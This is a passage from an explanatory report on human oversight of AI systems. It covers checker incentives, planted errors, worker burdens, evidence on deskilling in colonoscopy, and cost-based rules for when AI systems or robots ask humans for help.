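These averages imply that recruiters corrected roughly 95% of the 75%-accurate AI's mistakes but only about half of the 85%-accurate AI's. The theory predicts this drop, but the two systems made different mistakes, and the less accurate one's may have been easier to spot. Recruiters also wrongly overrode about 31% of the less accurate AI's correct recommendations and 22% of the more accurate AI's.

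Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85%-accurate AI would have done about ten percentage points better without the recruiters. For this task, removing the recruiter therefore makes more sense than trying to make her more attentive. He also notes that the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the worse one as performing "well", so it is unclear whether recruiters were reacting to the accuracy figures or to the wording.

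The study has been a working paper since 2022, and *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) still cites it as one. Collins wanted a replication and suspected that the accuracy result wouldn't hold up in one, though he was more optimistic about the time result. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is good evidence that people spend more time on work from an AI they know to be worse, but poor evidence that they end up more accurate.

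### Planted errors and random audits

Yin and colleagues propose that firms plant errors in the AI's output on a small share of tasks, without telling workers which ones, and pay a bonus only when a worker corrects a planted error. The worker's reward for checking then depends on how often the firm plants errors, not on how often the AI fails.

If the firm plants errors in 5% of tasks, the bonus in the first example falls to $1/(0.05 × 0.8), or $25, even if the AI almost never fails. The firm pays it on only 4% of tasks, so the average cost is $1 per task, the same as her cost of checking. Planting may also reduce the vigilance decrement, since errors are no longer rare.

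The worker must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones without doing a proper check. If a glance that costs 10 cents catches 80% of planted errors, she can glance at everything, collect the same bonuses, and miss most real failures. Yin and colleagues suggest planting mistakes that the AI has made in the past, since these look like real errors.

A bonus for finding errors can also encourage false alarms. In Yin and colleagues' main example, the worker labels data and has to supply the right answer, so she earns nothing by calling everything wrong. But if her job is only to approve or reject, she can collect every bonus by rejecting everything. The firm would then have to penalise her for rejecting correct work.

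Planting errors is also easier in some jobs than in others. If the worker misses a planted error, the firm has to remove it before it does harm. This is simple with data labels. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment couldn't run, which shows that safe tests are possible with coding agents too. Deliberately steering a car towards a barrier to test the driver's attention would be reckless.

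Yin and colleagues report that their approach cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. But they used existing datasets and assumed workers would respond as the theory predicts, so these savings don't show that real workers would respond that way.

Random audits help much less. Suppose the firm verifies 5% of outputs and pays a bonus only when a verified output is correct. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the bonus has to rise to $25,000 to keep the worker checking, so the firm still pays about $1,250 per task on average. The firm saves on verification but not on pay, because nearly all the outputs it audits would have been correct without the worker's checking.

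An audit can work better if it looks at how the worker checked instead of whether the output was right, since the firm can then reward the effort itself. But it is hard to find a measure that she can't easily fake. Dell'Acqua's recruiters clicked on about the same number of items with either AI, so a firm that counted clicks would have missed that the time they spent differed by more than half.

### Rewards for independent judgement

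In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) propose paying people extra for solving a problem themselves, because accepting the AI's answer takes no effort and working one out does. If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one loses nothing and the effort is worth a penny, a person does better to accept the AI's answer unless their own is at least 17 percentage points more likely to be right.

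They tested this with 180 people who identified 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, but their bonus for solving an image themselves was 6 pence and was paid only when the AI's confidence was low. The most anyone could earn in any group was £1.80.

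The targeted bonus made people rely less on bad advice and improved their results. The bonus that applied to every image encouraged people to chase the reward at the expense of accuracy, probably because it paid them to ignore the AI even when the AI was better than they were.

The targeted bonus works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Holstein and colleagues also chose the images so that people outperformed the AI on a third of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the bonus would help people find a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks, especially if the AI is confident when it fails.

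### Deliberately less capable assistance

Dell'Acqua suggests that firms may sometimes get better results from a worse AI, but this can work only within narrow limits. If the worker catches 80% of failures when she checks and none when she doesn't, checking can make up for an AI that fails up to five times as often. Replacing an unchecked AI that fails on 0.1% of tasks with a checked one that fails on 1% would double the rate of uncaught failures to 0.2%. Planting errors is usually better because it gives her the same reason to check without letting extra mistakes reach anyone.

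A weaker AI may also be useful because it draws on information the person doesn't have. Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that people often treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence when it is based on the same information they have seen. An AI trained on separate information avoids this double-counting, even if it is slightly less accurate.

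It also helps if the AI fails in predictable places. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of tasks overall, but all the failures fall within a recognisable 2% of tasks. The failure rate within that group is 5%, so a bonus of $25 is enough, and the firm has to offer it on only one task in 50. This costs about 50 cents per task on average, compared with $1,250 if failures could happen anywhere. Quicker checks also help, since halving *c* halves the bonus.

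### When less checking is a good thing

A worker may be right to stop checking. A check is worthwhile only if *pdL* is greater than *c*. With the same $1 check and $10,000 of harm per failure, the AI has to fail more than once in 8,000 tasks for checking to be worthwhile. If it fails once in 10,000, each $1 check prevents only 80 cents of harm on average, so paying people to keep checking would be wasteful.

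But workers can also stop checking too early, and then a better AI can cause more harm. Suppose the bonus is $500, so that workers check only if the AI fails on at least 0.25% of tasks. When the AI fails on 0.3%, they catch most of the failures, and 600 get through per million tasks. An update cuts the failure rate to 0.2%, the workers stop checking, and 2,000 get through. The workers save $1 million of effort, and everyone else suffers an extra $14 million of harm. Without checks, the AI would have to fail on less than 0.06% of tasks for the public to be safer than before the update.

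If each failure did only $500 of harm, the same change would be worthwhile, because the extra harm would be $700,000. The worker makes the right choice for society when her bonus equals the harm a failure does to everyone. She usually has much less at stake, and her employer may too.

Suppose the firm pays for $1,000 of the harm from each failure and strangers suffer the other $9,000. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a $1 check saves the firm 80 cents on average and the strangers $7.20. The check costs the firm more than it saves the firm, so even if the firm could watch its workers perfectly, it would tell them to skip it. Planted errors and better bonuses won't fix this, because the firm has no reason to use them unless someone makes it pay for more of the harm.

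The calculation also changes if people need practice to stay competent. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this and finds that the more reliable the AI is, the larger the share of cases people must work on themselves to keep their skill. A check that costs $1 may therefore be worth doing for the practice, even if the chance of catching an error today doesn't justify the cost.

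## What does the work do to the people who stand by and step in?

Supervising an AI takes time, but it can also tire, injure or distress people and weaken the skills they need to take over. These burdens are part of the standby cost (*s*) and the intervention cost (*k*), though it is easy to count only time when setting the cost of a check, a dollar in the examples above.

### Why watching is tiring

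Watching a machine is tiring, even when it rarely fails. In a 2008 review, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews found that people rate long watching tasks as demanding and are more stressed afterward. Driving researchers describe a similar problem, passive fatigue, in drivers who have to stay alert but have little to do. According to the University of Sydney's *Automated vehicles may encourage a new breed of distracted drivers* (2018), passive fatigue can set in after ten minutes.

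The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and many researchers average the six ratings.

In *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues (2023) studied people doing a remote supervisor's job. In their first experiment, 16 people sat at a copy of a control station that the car-parts maker Valeo uses and watched four simulated vehicles for 15 minutes at a time. They had to call out if heavy traffic appeared on a vehicle's route, a battery ran low or a camera feed froze. In sessions where they also drove a vehicle remotely, they missed about a quarter more alerts and reacted about a quarter more slowly.

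Equipment affects the burden. Average workload was 48.5 with ordinary screens and 56.5 with a virtual reality headset. In a second experiment, with 24 people, Kalamkar and colleagues rearranged the screens to suit monitoring alone, and workload fell by about 15%. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle* (Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham, 2024), 148 people drove a simulated car remotely. Moving the camera from the driver's eye level to the roof made most tasks faster and lowered frustration and mental demand, but it didn't change the collision rate.

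These scores are useful for comparing two versions of the same job, but they don't reliably measure how much of a burden either version is. Someone who gives three scales a 90 and three a 10 gets the same average as someone who gives all six a 50. A score of 60 also doesn't mean twice the burden of a 30. And because people usually fill in the questionnaire afterwards, a dull shift with one terrifying minute may get a middling score.

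Researchers also try to measure workload with physiological signals such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity. These can track strain from moment to moment without interrupting anyone, but heart rate also goes up with heat, movement and coffee. *Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment*, a study of people controlling robots from a distance, favours measuring how well they do the task. But people can keep up their performance by trying harder, so this measure can miss a rise in workload.

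### Getting back to an interrupted task

In a 2008 experiment by Mark, Gudith and Klocke, people answered office e-mails with and without interruptions. They finished sooner when they were interrupted, with no measurable loss of quality, but they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. An employer who measured only speed and quality would miss this strain.

In other tasks, interruptions do hurt performance. In 2014, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had 300 people repeat a series of steps at a computer in a fixed order. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. Answering an approval prompt can take that long.

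Returning to an interrupted task can take longer than answering the request that interrupted it. For example, a programmer who gets 600 approval requests a week and answers each in six seconds would spend an hour answering them. If she then needs ten seconds each time to remember what she was doing, the total is about two hours and 40 minutes. She loses most of that time even when the request was unnecessary, so *k* should include it for false alarms too.

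### Physical strain

A remote driver sees movement that her body doesn't feel, which can make her sick. In the experiments by Kalamkar and colleagues, the average score on a simulator sickness questionnaire, which covers fatigue and eye strain as well as nausea, was 29 with screens and 41.6 with a headset. Better headsets may close the gap, since half of the 24 people in a third experiment preferred a newer model to the screens. But the sessions were short and the volunteers were young, with an average age of 25 in the first experiment, so the results are a poor guide to how a 50-year-old feels at the end of a shift.

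Passengers bear some of the discomfort of remote driving, which a firm would miss if it surveyed only its remote drivers. *Occupants’ Motion Comfort and Driver’s Feel* (2024) compared remote and normal driving of the same vehicle and found about 25% more motion sickness under remote driving, along with faster steering movements.

Operators may not report sickness until it is bad, so *Combined Method Comprising Low Burden Physiological Measurements with Dry Electrodes* tries to recognise it from body signals. In a simulator, eleven experienced excavator operators repeatedly lifted an oil drum, turned it around and put it down. They rated their sickness, drowsiness and fatigue each time the drum touched the ground, so that software could learn which signals went with which ratings.

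People often control robot arms by moving a second arm that the robot copies. The second arm has a wide range of motion, which can force the person holding it into awkward postures.

Freeing or resetting a robot is riskier, because the worker has to enter an area that fences and sensors normally keep people out of, and the robot can hit her if it starts moving again. Layne (2023) found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. In most of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Forty-one deaths is a small number for 26 years, but the count leaves out injuries, and nobody counted how often workers went near the robots. The risk per intervention, which is needed to calculate *k*, is therefore unknown.

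A firm can also raise this risk by making its robots more cautious. If a robot stops twice as often to protect its load, someone has to go and restart it twice as often. Staff who move stalled robotaxis by hand face the same problem in traffic.

Test drivers and remote operators also sit through long shifts. As with the time a driver spends watching the road, whether the sitting is an added burden of supervision depends on what they would otherwise be doing. It is not if they would be driving the car, but it is if they would have a more active job.

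### Inheriting only the bad cases

When an AI takes over the easy work, the remaining workers are left with a higher share of hard cases. Suppose 20 customer-service workers handle 1,000 chats a day, 100 of them with angry customers. Each worker gets 50 customers, five of them angry. The firm brings in an AI that resolves 800 of the calm chats. Four workers can handle the other 200, but 25 of each worker's 50 customers are now angry.

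The total burden has probably grown, even though the number of angry customers hasn't changed and 16 workers no longer deal with any. The 25th angry customer of the day is harder to bear than the fifth, and the remaining workers have fewer easy chats in which to recover. Some customers will also be angrier because the AI has already failed them. Workers may protect themselves by trying less hard, as Alibaba's staff did in angry chats.

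Content moderation is the extreme case. Software removes much of the prohibited material on social media, and people review the posts it can't decide on, which may include depictions of killings and child abuse. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit brought on behalf of about 11,250 American moderators, some of whom had developed post-traumatic stress disorder. In a later lawsuit in Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed the disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators.

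These cases are good evidence that the work can make people seriously ill, but they don't show how often it does, because people who join a lawsuit are more likely to be ill than those who don't. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to test moderators when they start the job and follow them after they leave.

Automation can concentrate this harm, but it can also reduce it, because no moderator has to look at an image that software removes by itself. The people who benefit are those the firm no longer needs to hire as moderators, so a survey of the remaining moderators doesn't include them.

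### Do doctors get worse when they work with AI?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that people lose skill by working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Doctors worked with or without it depending on the date.

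Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before clinics introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the change, while doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
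|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by six percentage points. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), though its true size could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies, so most of the missed growths were probably less serious.

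Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the software and searched less carefully without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the image less when they used AI.

Other explanations are possible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have been rushed or tired. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 after it. But the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the doctors may not have been busier overall.

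A change in the patients is harder to rule out. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the paper doesn't make clear how patients ended up in the later group without AI. It also doesn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find.

If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection should also have fallen with the software on. It fell by three points, though that could be chance. The figures could mean either that the doctors became worse and the software made up for about half of the loss, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas and the software helped a little. The three-month comparison can't show which explanation is right.

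Even if the doctors did change, they may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with reliable software may sensibly spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel, which becomes dangerous only when the software is off or wrong.

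The letter recommends regular practice with the AI switched off, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes something similar, comparing it to pilots practising without autopilot. But the Polish doctors already had plenty of practice without AI, since the software was off for almost half of their later colonoscopies. If the decline was real, that practice wasn't enough to prevent it. Doctors might also need feedback on what they missed. In their reply to the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for proper trials.

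A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after a period with AI.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
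| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with AI. Their detection rate afterwards was still higher than before, but the difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctors did the procedures. Three doctors with low detection rates had done few of the later ones. The experienced doctors, who are most like those in the Polish study, didn't benefit from the AI. Perhaps they never came to rely on it. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is also consistent with a fall of about five points.

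The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, a result that the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes as reassuring. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

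There is little evidence of a lasting loss of medical skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence only in the Polish colonoscopy study. A dip in attention on days without the software would fit that study's results at least as well as a lasting loss of skill. Still, Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

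The importance of such a dip depends on how often the AI is off. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by eight points. If doctors find six points less without it, patients as a whole are still better off unless the AI is off for more than 57% of colonoscopies. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials exaggerate the gain, because the doctors in them may already do worse on days without AI. If the true gain is only two points, the threshold falls to 25%.

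There is no such compensation for someone whose whole job is to back up an AI, because she is useful only when it fails. Suppose her catch rate falls from 80% to 63%, the same proportional drop as in the Polish detection rate. If the AI fails once in 1,000 tasks and does $10,000 of harm per failure, the cost of missed failures rises from $2.00 to about $3.70 a task. That increase is almost as large as the increase from doubling a $2 standby cost.

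### Responsibility with little control

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 people working in cancer radiotherapy, including doctors, physicists and hospital administrators. Their hospital had introduced software that drafts radiation plans for staff to review and adjust. Planning became 15% faster and staff reported more confidence. After a few months, though, one specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted approving plans too quickly. Others feared becoming "bystanders in their own practice".

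These interviews and workshops are good evidence of how the staff felt, but weaker evidence that their judgment got worse. The distress is itself a harm. Radiation can't be undone, and a doctor who signs a plan she doesn't fully understand is still responsible for the patient.

Taking back control can also feel risky. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by Science Media Centre España, points out that a doctor who overrules the software and is wrong has to defend the decision, so agreeing may seem safer. The risk of legal blame adds to the pressure to agree.

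Research on other jobs suggests that responsibility without control can damage health. In 2012, Kivimäki and colleagues pooled studies of nearly 200,000 Europeans and found about 23% more coronary heart disease among people whose jobs combined high demands with little control. People in such jobs may differ in other ways that affect their hearts. It is also unclear whether the result applies to a supervisor who mostly waits, because she has little control but faces few demands until something goes wrong.

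### Automation that spares workers

The alternative to supervising a machine may be a worse job. An excavator operator who works from a control room may feel sick, but she escapes the noise, vibration and danger of the site. Operators who handle nuclear waste through a robot put up with awkward postures to stay away from radiation.

The best evidence covers industrial robots in general. Gihleb and colleagues (2022) compared American regions that adopted robots at different rates. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots came with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. In Germany, a similar increase reduced disability by 5% with no clear effect on mental health. But American areas with more robots also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol, possibly because people lost jobs or pay. The workers who became safer may therefore not be the ones who were harmed. Most of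 these robots work without a person watching them, so the results are weak evidence about standby work.

Analysts should measure *s* and *k* relative to the job the person would otherwise have. If remote work costs an operator $5 a day in nausea but spares her $20 a day in noise and danger, her net burden is negative. An analyst who counts only the nausea will get the sign wrong.

### Turning burdens into dollars

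Three methods cover most of these burdens, and this invented example uses all three. A warehouse worker earns $24 an hour packing orders and also frees robots when they jam. Each jam takes her three minutes, plus two to get back into her packing, so an intervention costs $2 in time. Suppose each intervention also carries a 1-in-50,000 chance of an injury that costs $100,000 in treatment, lost work and pain. That adds an expected $2, bringing *k* to $4. If she wants an extra $1.20 an hour for being on call, and the robots do 60 tasks an hour, *s* is two cents a task.

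| Method | Works best for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the wage rate | Interruptions, delays, hours on watch | How unpleasant the time is |
| Extra pay workers require | Boredom, discomfort, known dangers | Harm that workers don't foresee or can't refuse |
| Cost of lost health | Injuries and diagnosed illness | Misery that isn't an illness, and illness that appears after the worker has left |

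The same burden is easy to count twice. If the warehouse pays her by the hour just to watch the robots, *s* already includes the minutes she spends freeing them, and those minutes belong in *k* only if other work suffers.

The opposite mistake is more likely with psychological harm. A new moderator who doesn't know that the job might give her nightmares for years won't ask for extra pay to cover them. The Facebook settlement, about $4,600 per moderator before legal fees, gives a rough idea of the health cost. If each moderator had reviewed 100,000 items, that cost would be less than five cents an item. But a settlement depends on each side's bargaining position as well as the harm, and this one paid nothing to moderators outside the United States.

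All three methods make a burden look smaller when a poorer person bears it. In 2023, *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Ten hours of such work would cost a firm $200 in a country where reviewers earn $20 an hour, and $20 in a country where they earn $2. Moving the work to the second country counts as a $180 saving, although someone still spends ten hours reading the same material. Extra pay is also lower where wages are low, and so are health costs if the analyst measures them by lost wages and local medical bills.

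Part of the saving is real, since the firm has $180 more to spend on something else. The Kenyan worker may also be better off with the job than without it, so a rule that kept the work in rich countries could hurt her. But a dollar matters more to her. If each doubling of income benefits people equally, a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. With that adjustment, her ten hours count as $200 again, so moving the work has not reduced the burden.

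Many analysts are reluctant to weight dollars this way because the result depends heavily on how quickly they assume extra money loses its value. They can instead report hours of exposure and cases of illness alongside the dollar total. If the work moves abroad and the dollar cost falls by 90% while the hours and illnesses stay the same, readers can see that the saving came from lower wages.

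## When should the system ask for help?

A system that rarely asks for help makes mistakes a person could have prevented, while one that asks constantly wastes that person's effort and makes them less attentive. If the system can estimate how likely it is to fail, it can use a simple rule to decide when to ask.

### The asking threshold

Let *q* be the chance that the system fails at the particular task in front of it. If it carries on alone, the expected harm is *qL*. If it asks, the intervention costs *k* and the person repairs a share *d* of failures, so the expected cost is *k* + *q*(1−*d*)*L*. Asking is cheaper if:

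*q* > *k*/(*dL*)

With *k* = $5, *d* = 0.8 and *L* = $10,000, the threshold is about 0.06%, so the system should ask even when it estimates a 99.9% chance of success. If each request also displaces other work worth $35, *k* rises to $40 and the threshold to 0.5%. If a failure does less than $6.25 of harm, a $5 request is never worthwhile. The standby cost doesn't affect the threshold because the firm pays it whether or not the system asks.

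The rule leaves out the harm from mistaken overrides. Suppose that when the system asks about a task it would have got right, the person wrongly overrides it 2% of the time, and 5% of those overrides do $10,000 of harm. Each unnecessary request then adds $10 of expected harm, and the threshold triples to about 0.19%.

It also leaves out delay. A wait that costs a customer $1 raises the threshold only to 0.075%, but a car that can't wait for an answer needs a safe fallback in the meantime, such as slowing down. Asking late creates another problem, because the person takes on a task that has already gone wrong, as with late handovers in Alibaba's customer service.

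The most serious omission is that each request can make the person less attentive to later ones. In Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to 5% as they saw more prompts. With those catch rates instead of 80%, the threshold would rise from about 0.3% to 1% over the session. Suppose one extra request lowers her catch rate by a tenth of a percentage point on each of the next 100 requests, one of which involves a real failure. The extra request then adds $10 of expected harm, twice what it costs to answer.

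### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The asking threshold is a version of an older rule. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace research on systems that can decline to answer back to 1970, when Chow studied the trade-off between making errors and rejecting uncertain cases. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of *c*, Chow's rule is to answer only when the best answer has a probability above 1−*c*. When the losses are measured in dollars, *c* is *k*/*L*, so Chow's rule gives the asking threshold when the person being asked never makes mistakes.

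*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and *c* = 0.2. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and declines in between. The answer is the same at 88% as at 96%, so developers can train a system to recognise which side of each threshold a case falls on without estimating the exact probability. The cost of declining can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so the threshold for asking could be higher at three in the morning than at noon.

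Chow's rule does not depend on how accurate the person is on each kind of case. Suppose an error costs $100 and asking a radiologist costs $5. On clear X-rays, the system is right 90% of the time and the radiologist 99%. On blurred ones, the system is right 70% of the time and the radiologist 60%. With these costs, Chow's rule has the system ask for help whenever it is less than 95% sure, so it hands over both kinds. Each $5 request saves $9 of expected harm on a clear X-ray but adds $10 on a blurred one.

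"Learning to defer" deals with this by training the system to recognise when a person would do better. In Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), a single model learns both to predict and to decide which cases to hand over. If asking has a cost *k*, the model should defer when the system's error rate on a case exceeds the person's by more than *k*/*L*. This rule allows for mistaken takeovers, because the person's error rate includes the cases where she replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The model can also concentrate on the cases that the person finds difficult, which helps most when data are limited.

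To learn this, the model needs examples of the person's decisions, and these can go out of date. A radiologist who used to see every scan may perform differently once she sees only the 50 hardest ones each day. Mozannar and Sontag also point out that the person may have information the system lacks, for example because of privacy rules. The system then has to predict when information it can't see will help.

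*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to choosing both which expert should handle a case and what extra information that expert should get. The system minimises errors plus the fees for the expert and the information. A hospital could use something like this to decide whether to pay for a second scan before a specialist looks at a case.

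### When the confidence estimates are wrong

A system's estimates are calibrated if, for example, it fails on 1% of the tasks that it gives a 1% chance of failure. Both Chow's rule and learning to defer can give very poor results when the estimates are not calibrated.

Suppose the system estimates a 0.01% chance of failure on tasks that it actually fails 1% of the time. Its estimate is below the original threshold of 0.06%, so it never asks, and the expected harm is $100 a task. Asking would have cut the expected cost to $25. If it instead estimates 1% when the real rate is 0.01%, it asks every time and spends $5 a task to prevent 80 cents of expected harm. Overconfidence is about 18 times as costly as underconfidence in this example, but the ratio would be much smaller if failures were cheap.

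*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. Learning to defer depends on estimates of both the system's error rate and the person's. If the system in the X-ray example overestimates its accuracy on clear images as 97% instead of 90%, it will calculate that asking the radiologist saves only $2 and will stop asking her, even though she would save $9.

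Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two situations in which a system should decline to answer. In ambiguous cases, the system can't determine the right answer from the information it has, perhaps because something important is missing. More training data may not help. In novel cases, the input is unlike anything in the training data, for example because a sensor has broken. Novel cases are more dangerous for a system that relies on its own confidence, because it may be highly confident in a wrong answer. Developers can add a separate filter that compares each input with the training data, but it usually misses ambiguous cases, because they resemble that data.

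A very low threshold also makes it hard to check whether estimates are accurate enough. To be 95% confident that the tasks a system handles alone fail less than 0.0625% of the time, a firm would need to check about 4,800 of them without finding any failures.

### Robots that limit how often they ask

Some robotics researchers have designed systems that account for the burden of asking a person for help. These systems use imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying a person's demonstrations. The person also takes control when the robot struggles, and the robot learns from these corrections.

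Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the person's burden as the time she spends switching plus the time she spends acting:

burden = (delay per switch × number of switches) + number of human actions

The switching delay is measured in units of the time one action takes. If a person takes over ten times for two actions each, she makes 20 switches, because she has to take control and hand it back each time. If she takes over twice for ten actions each, she makes four. With a delay of five units per switch, her 20 actions and the switches together take 120 units in the first pattern and 40 in the second.

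An earlier method, SafeDAgger, predicts how far the robot's next action would differ from the person's. It hands control to the person when the predicted difference is above a threshold and takes it back when the predicted difference falls below the same threshold, so control can switch back and forth rapidly. LazyDAgger hands over control in the same way, but takes it back only when the actual difference between the robot's proposed action and the person's falls below a stricter threshold. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 has a similar gap between its thresholds.

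Hoque and colleagues tested both methods on a real robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, line it up and fold it into a triangle. Each method had ten attempts.

| | No help | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Switches of control | – | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | – | 34 | 43 |

LazyDAgger needed more human actions but was less of a burden overall if a switch took at least 0.28 times as long as an action. Because both methods used the same rule for asking, the improvement came from letting the person finish helping. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot didn't ask when it should have, which longer interventions can't fix.

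Ten attempts is a small number, and LazyDAgger's advantage was less clear in simulations of walking and running robots, where another program acted as the supervisor. It reduced switches by 46% to 79%, but in one of the three simulations it reduced the supervisor's burden only if a switch took more than 7.6 times as long as an action.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the same group's next method, lets the person set a budget for requests. It defines burden as the number of interventions multiplied by the sum of the switching delay and the average length of an intervention. Training a robot to stay within a limit on this total is hard, so the method limits how often the robot asks for help instead. With a budget of 1%, the robot should ask at about 1% of time steps.

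The robot asks for help when either novelty or risk is in the top 1% of the values it has seen so far. Novelty is the amount of disagreement among five versions of the robot's control software, each trained on a different sample of the demonstrations. Risk is the estimated chance that the robot won't complete the task from its current position. A robot trying to push a ring over a peg, for example, may be in a familiar position but still likely to fail.

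A budget doesn't require a dollar value for the person's time, but it only ranks situations and doesn't test whether each one is worth a request. A robot that is almost always safe will still ask in its riskiest 1% of situations, and one that is often in danger won't ask often enough. A budget also implies a price for each request. In the first example, if the cut-off for the riskiest 1% is a 0.5% chance of failure, the implied price is $40. Separate limits for novelty and risk can also add up to more than the budget. In the ring experiment, the robot asked at 1.15% of steps because of novelty and at 0.79% because of risk, for a total of almost twice the 1% budget.

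After training in simulation, ThriftyDAgger's robot put the ring on the peg without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. But part of this gain probably came from extra teaching. ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger asked for help about equally often during training (84 and 82 times), but the person controlled ThriftyDAgger's robot for 42% of the time steps and LazyDAgger's for only 10%, so a system that interrupts people rarely can still require a lot of their work.

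In a second experiment, ten people each looked after three simulated robots. In one condition, they played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help. In the comparison condition, they watched all three robots continuously and decided when to step in.

| | Watching | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
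| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Seconds spent controlling robots | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than when people watched them, and people could do something else between requests for help. A robot that asks for help at the right times can reduce the time people spend on standby as well as the number of interventions. Participants found watching and SafeDAgger more frustrating than the other two methods, and complained that SafeDAgger's robots kept asking for help in very similar situations. The experiment had only ten participants, so the size of these gains is uncertain. Robots that failed did no damage, so the results don't show whether people could safely stop watching a dangerous machine.

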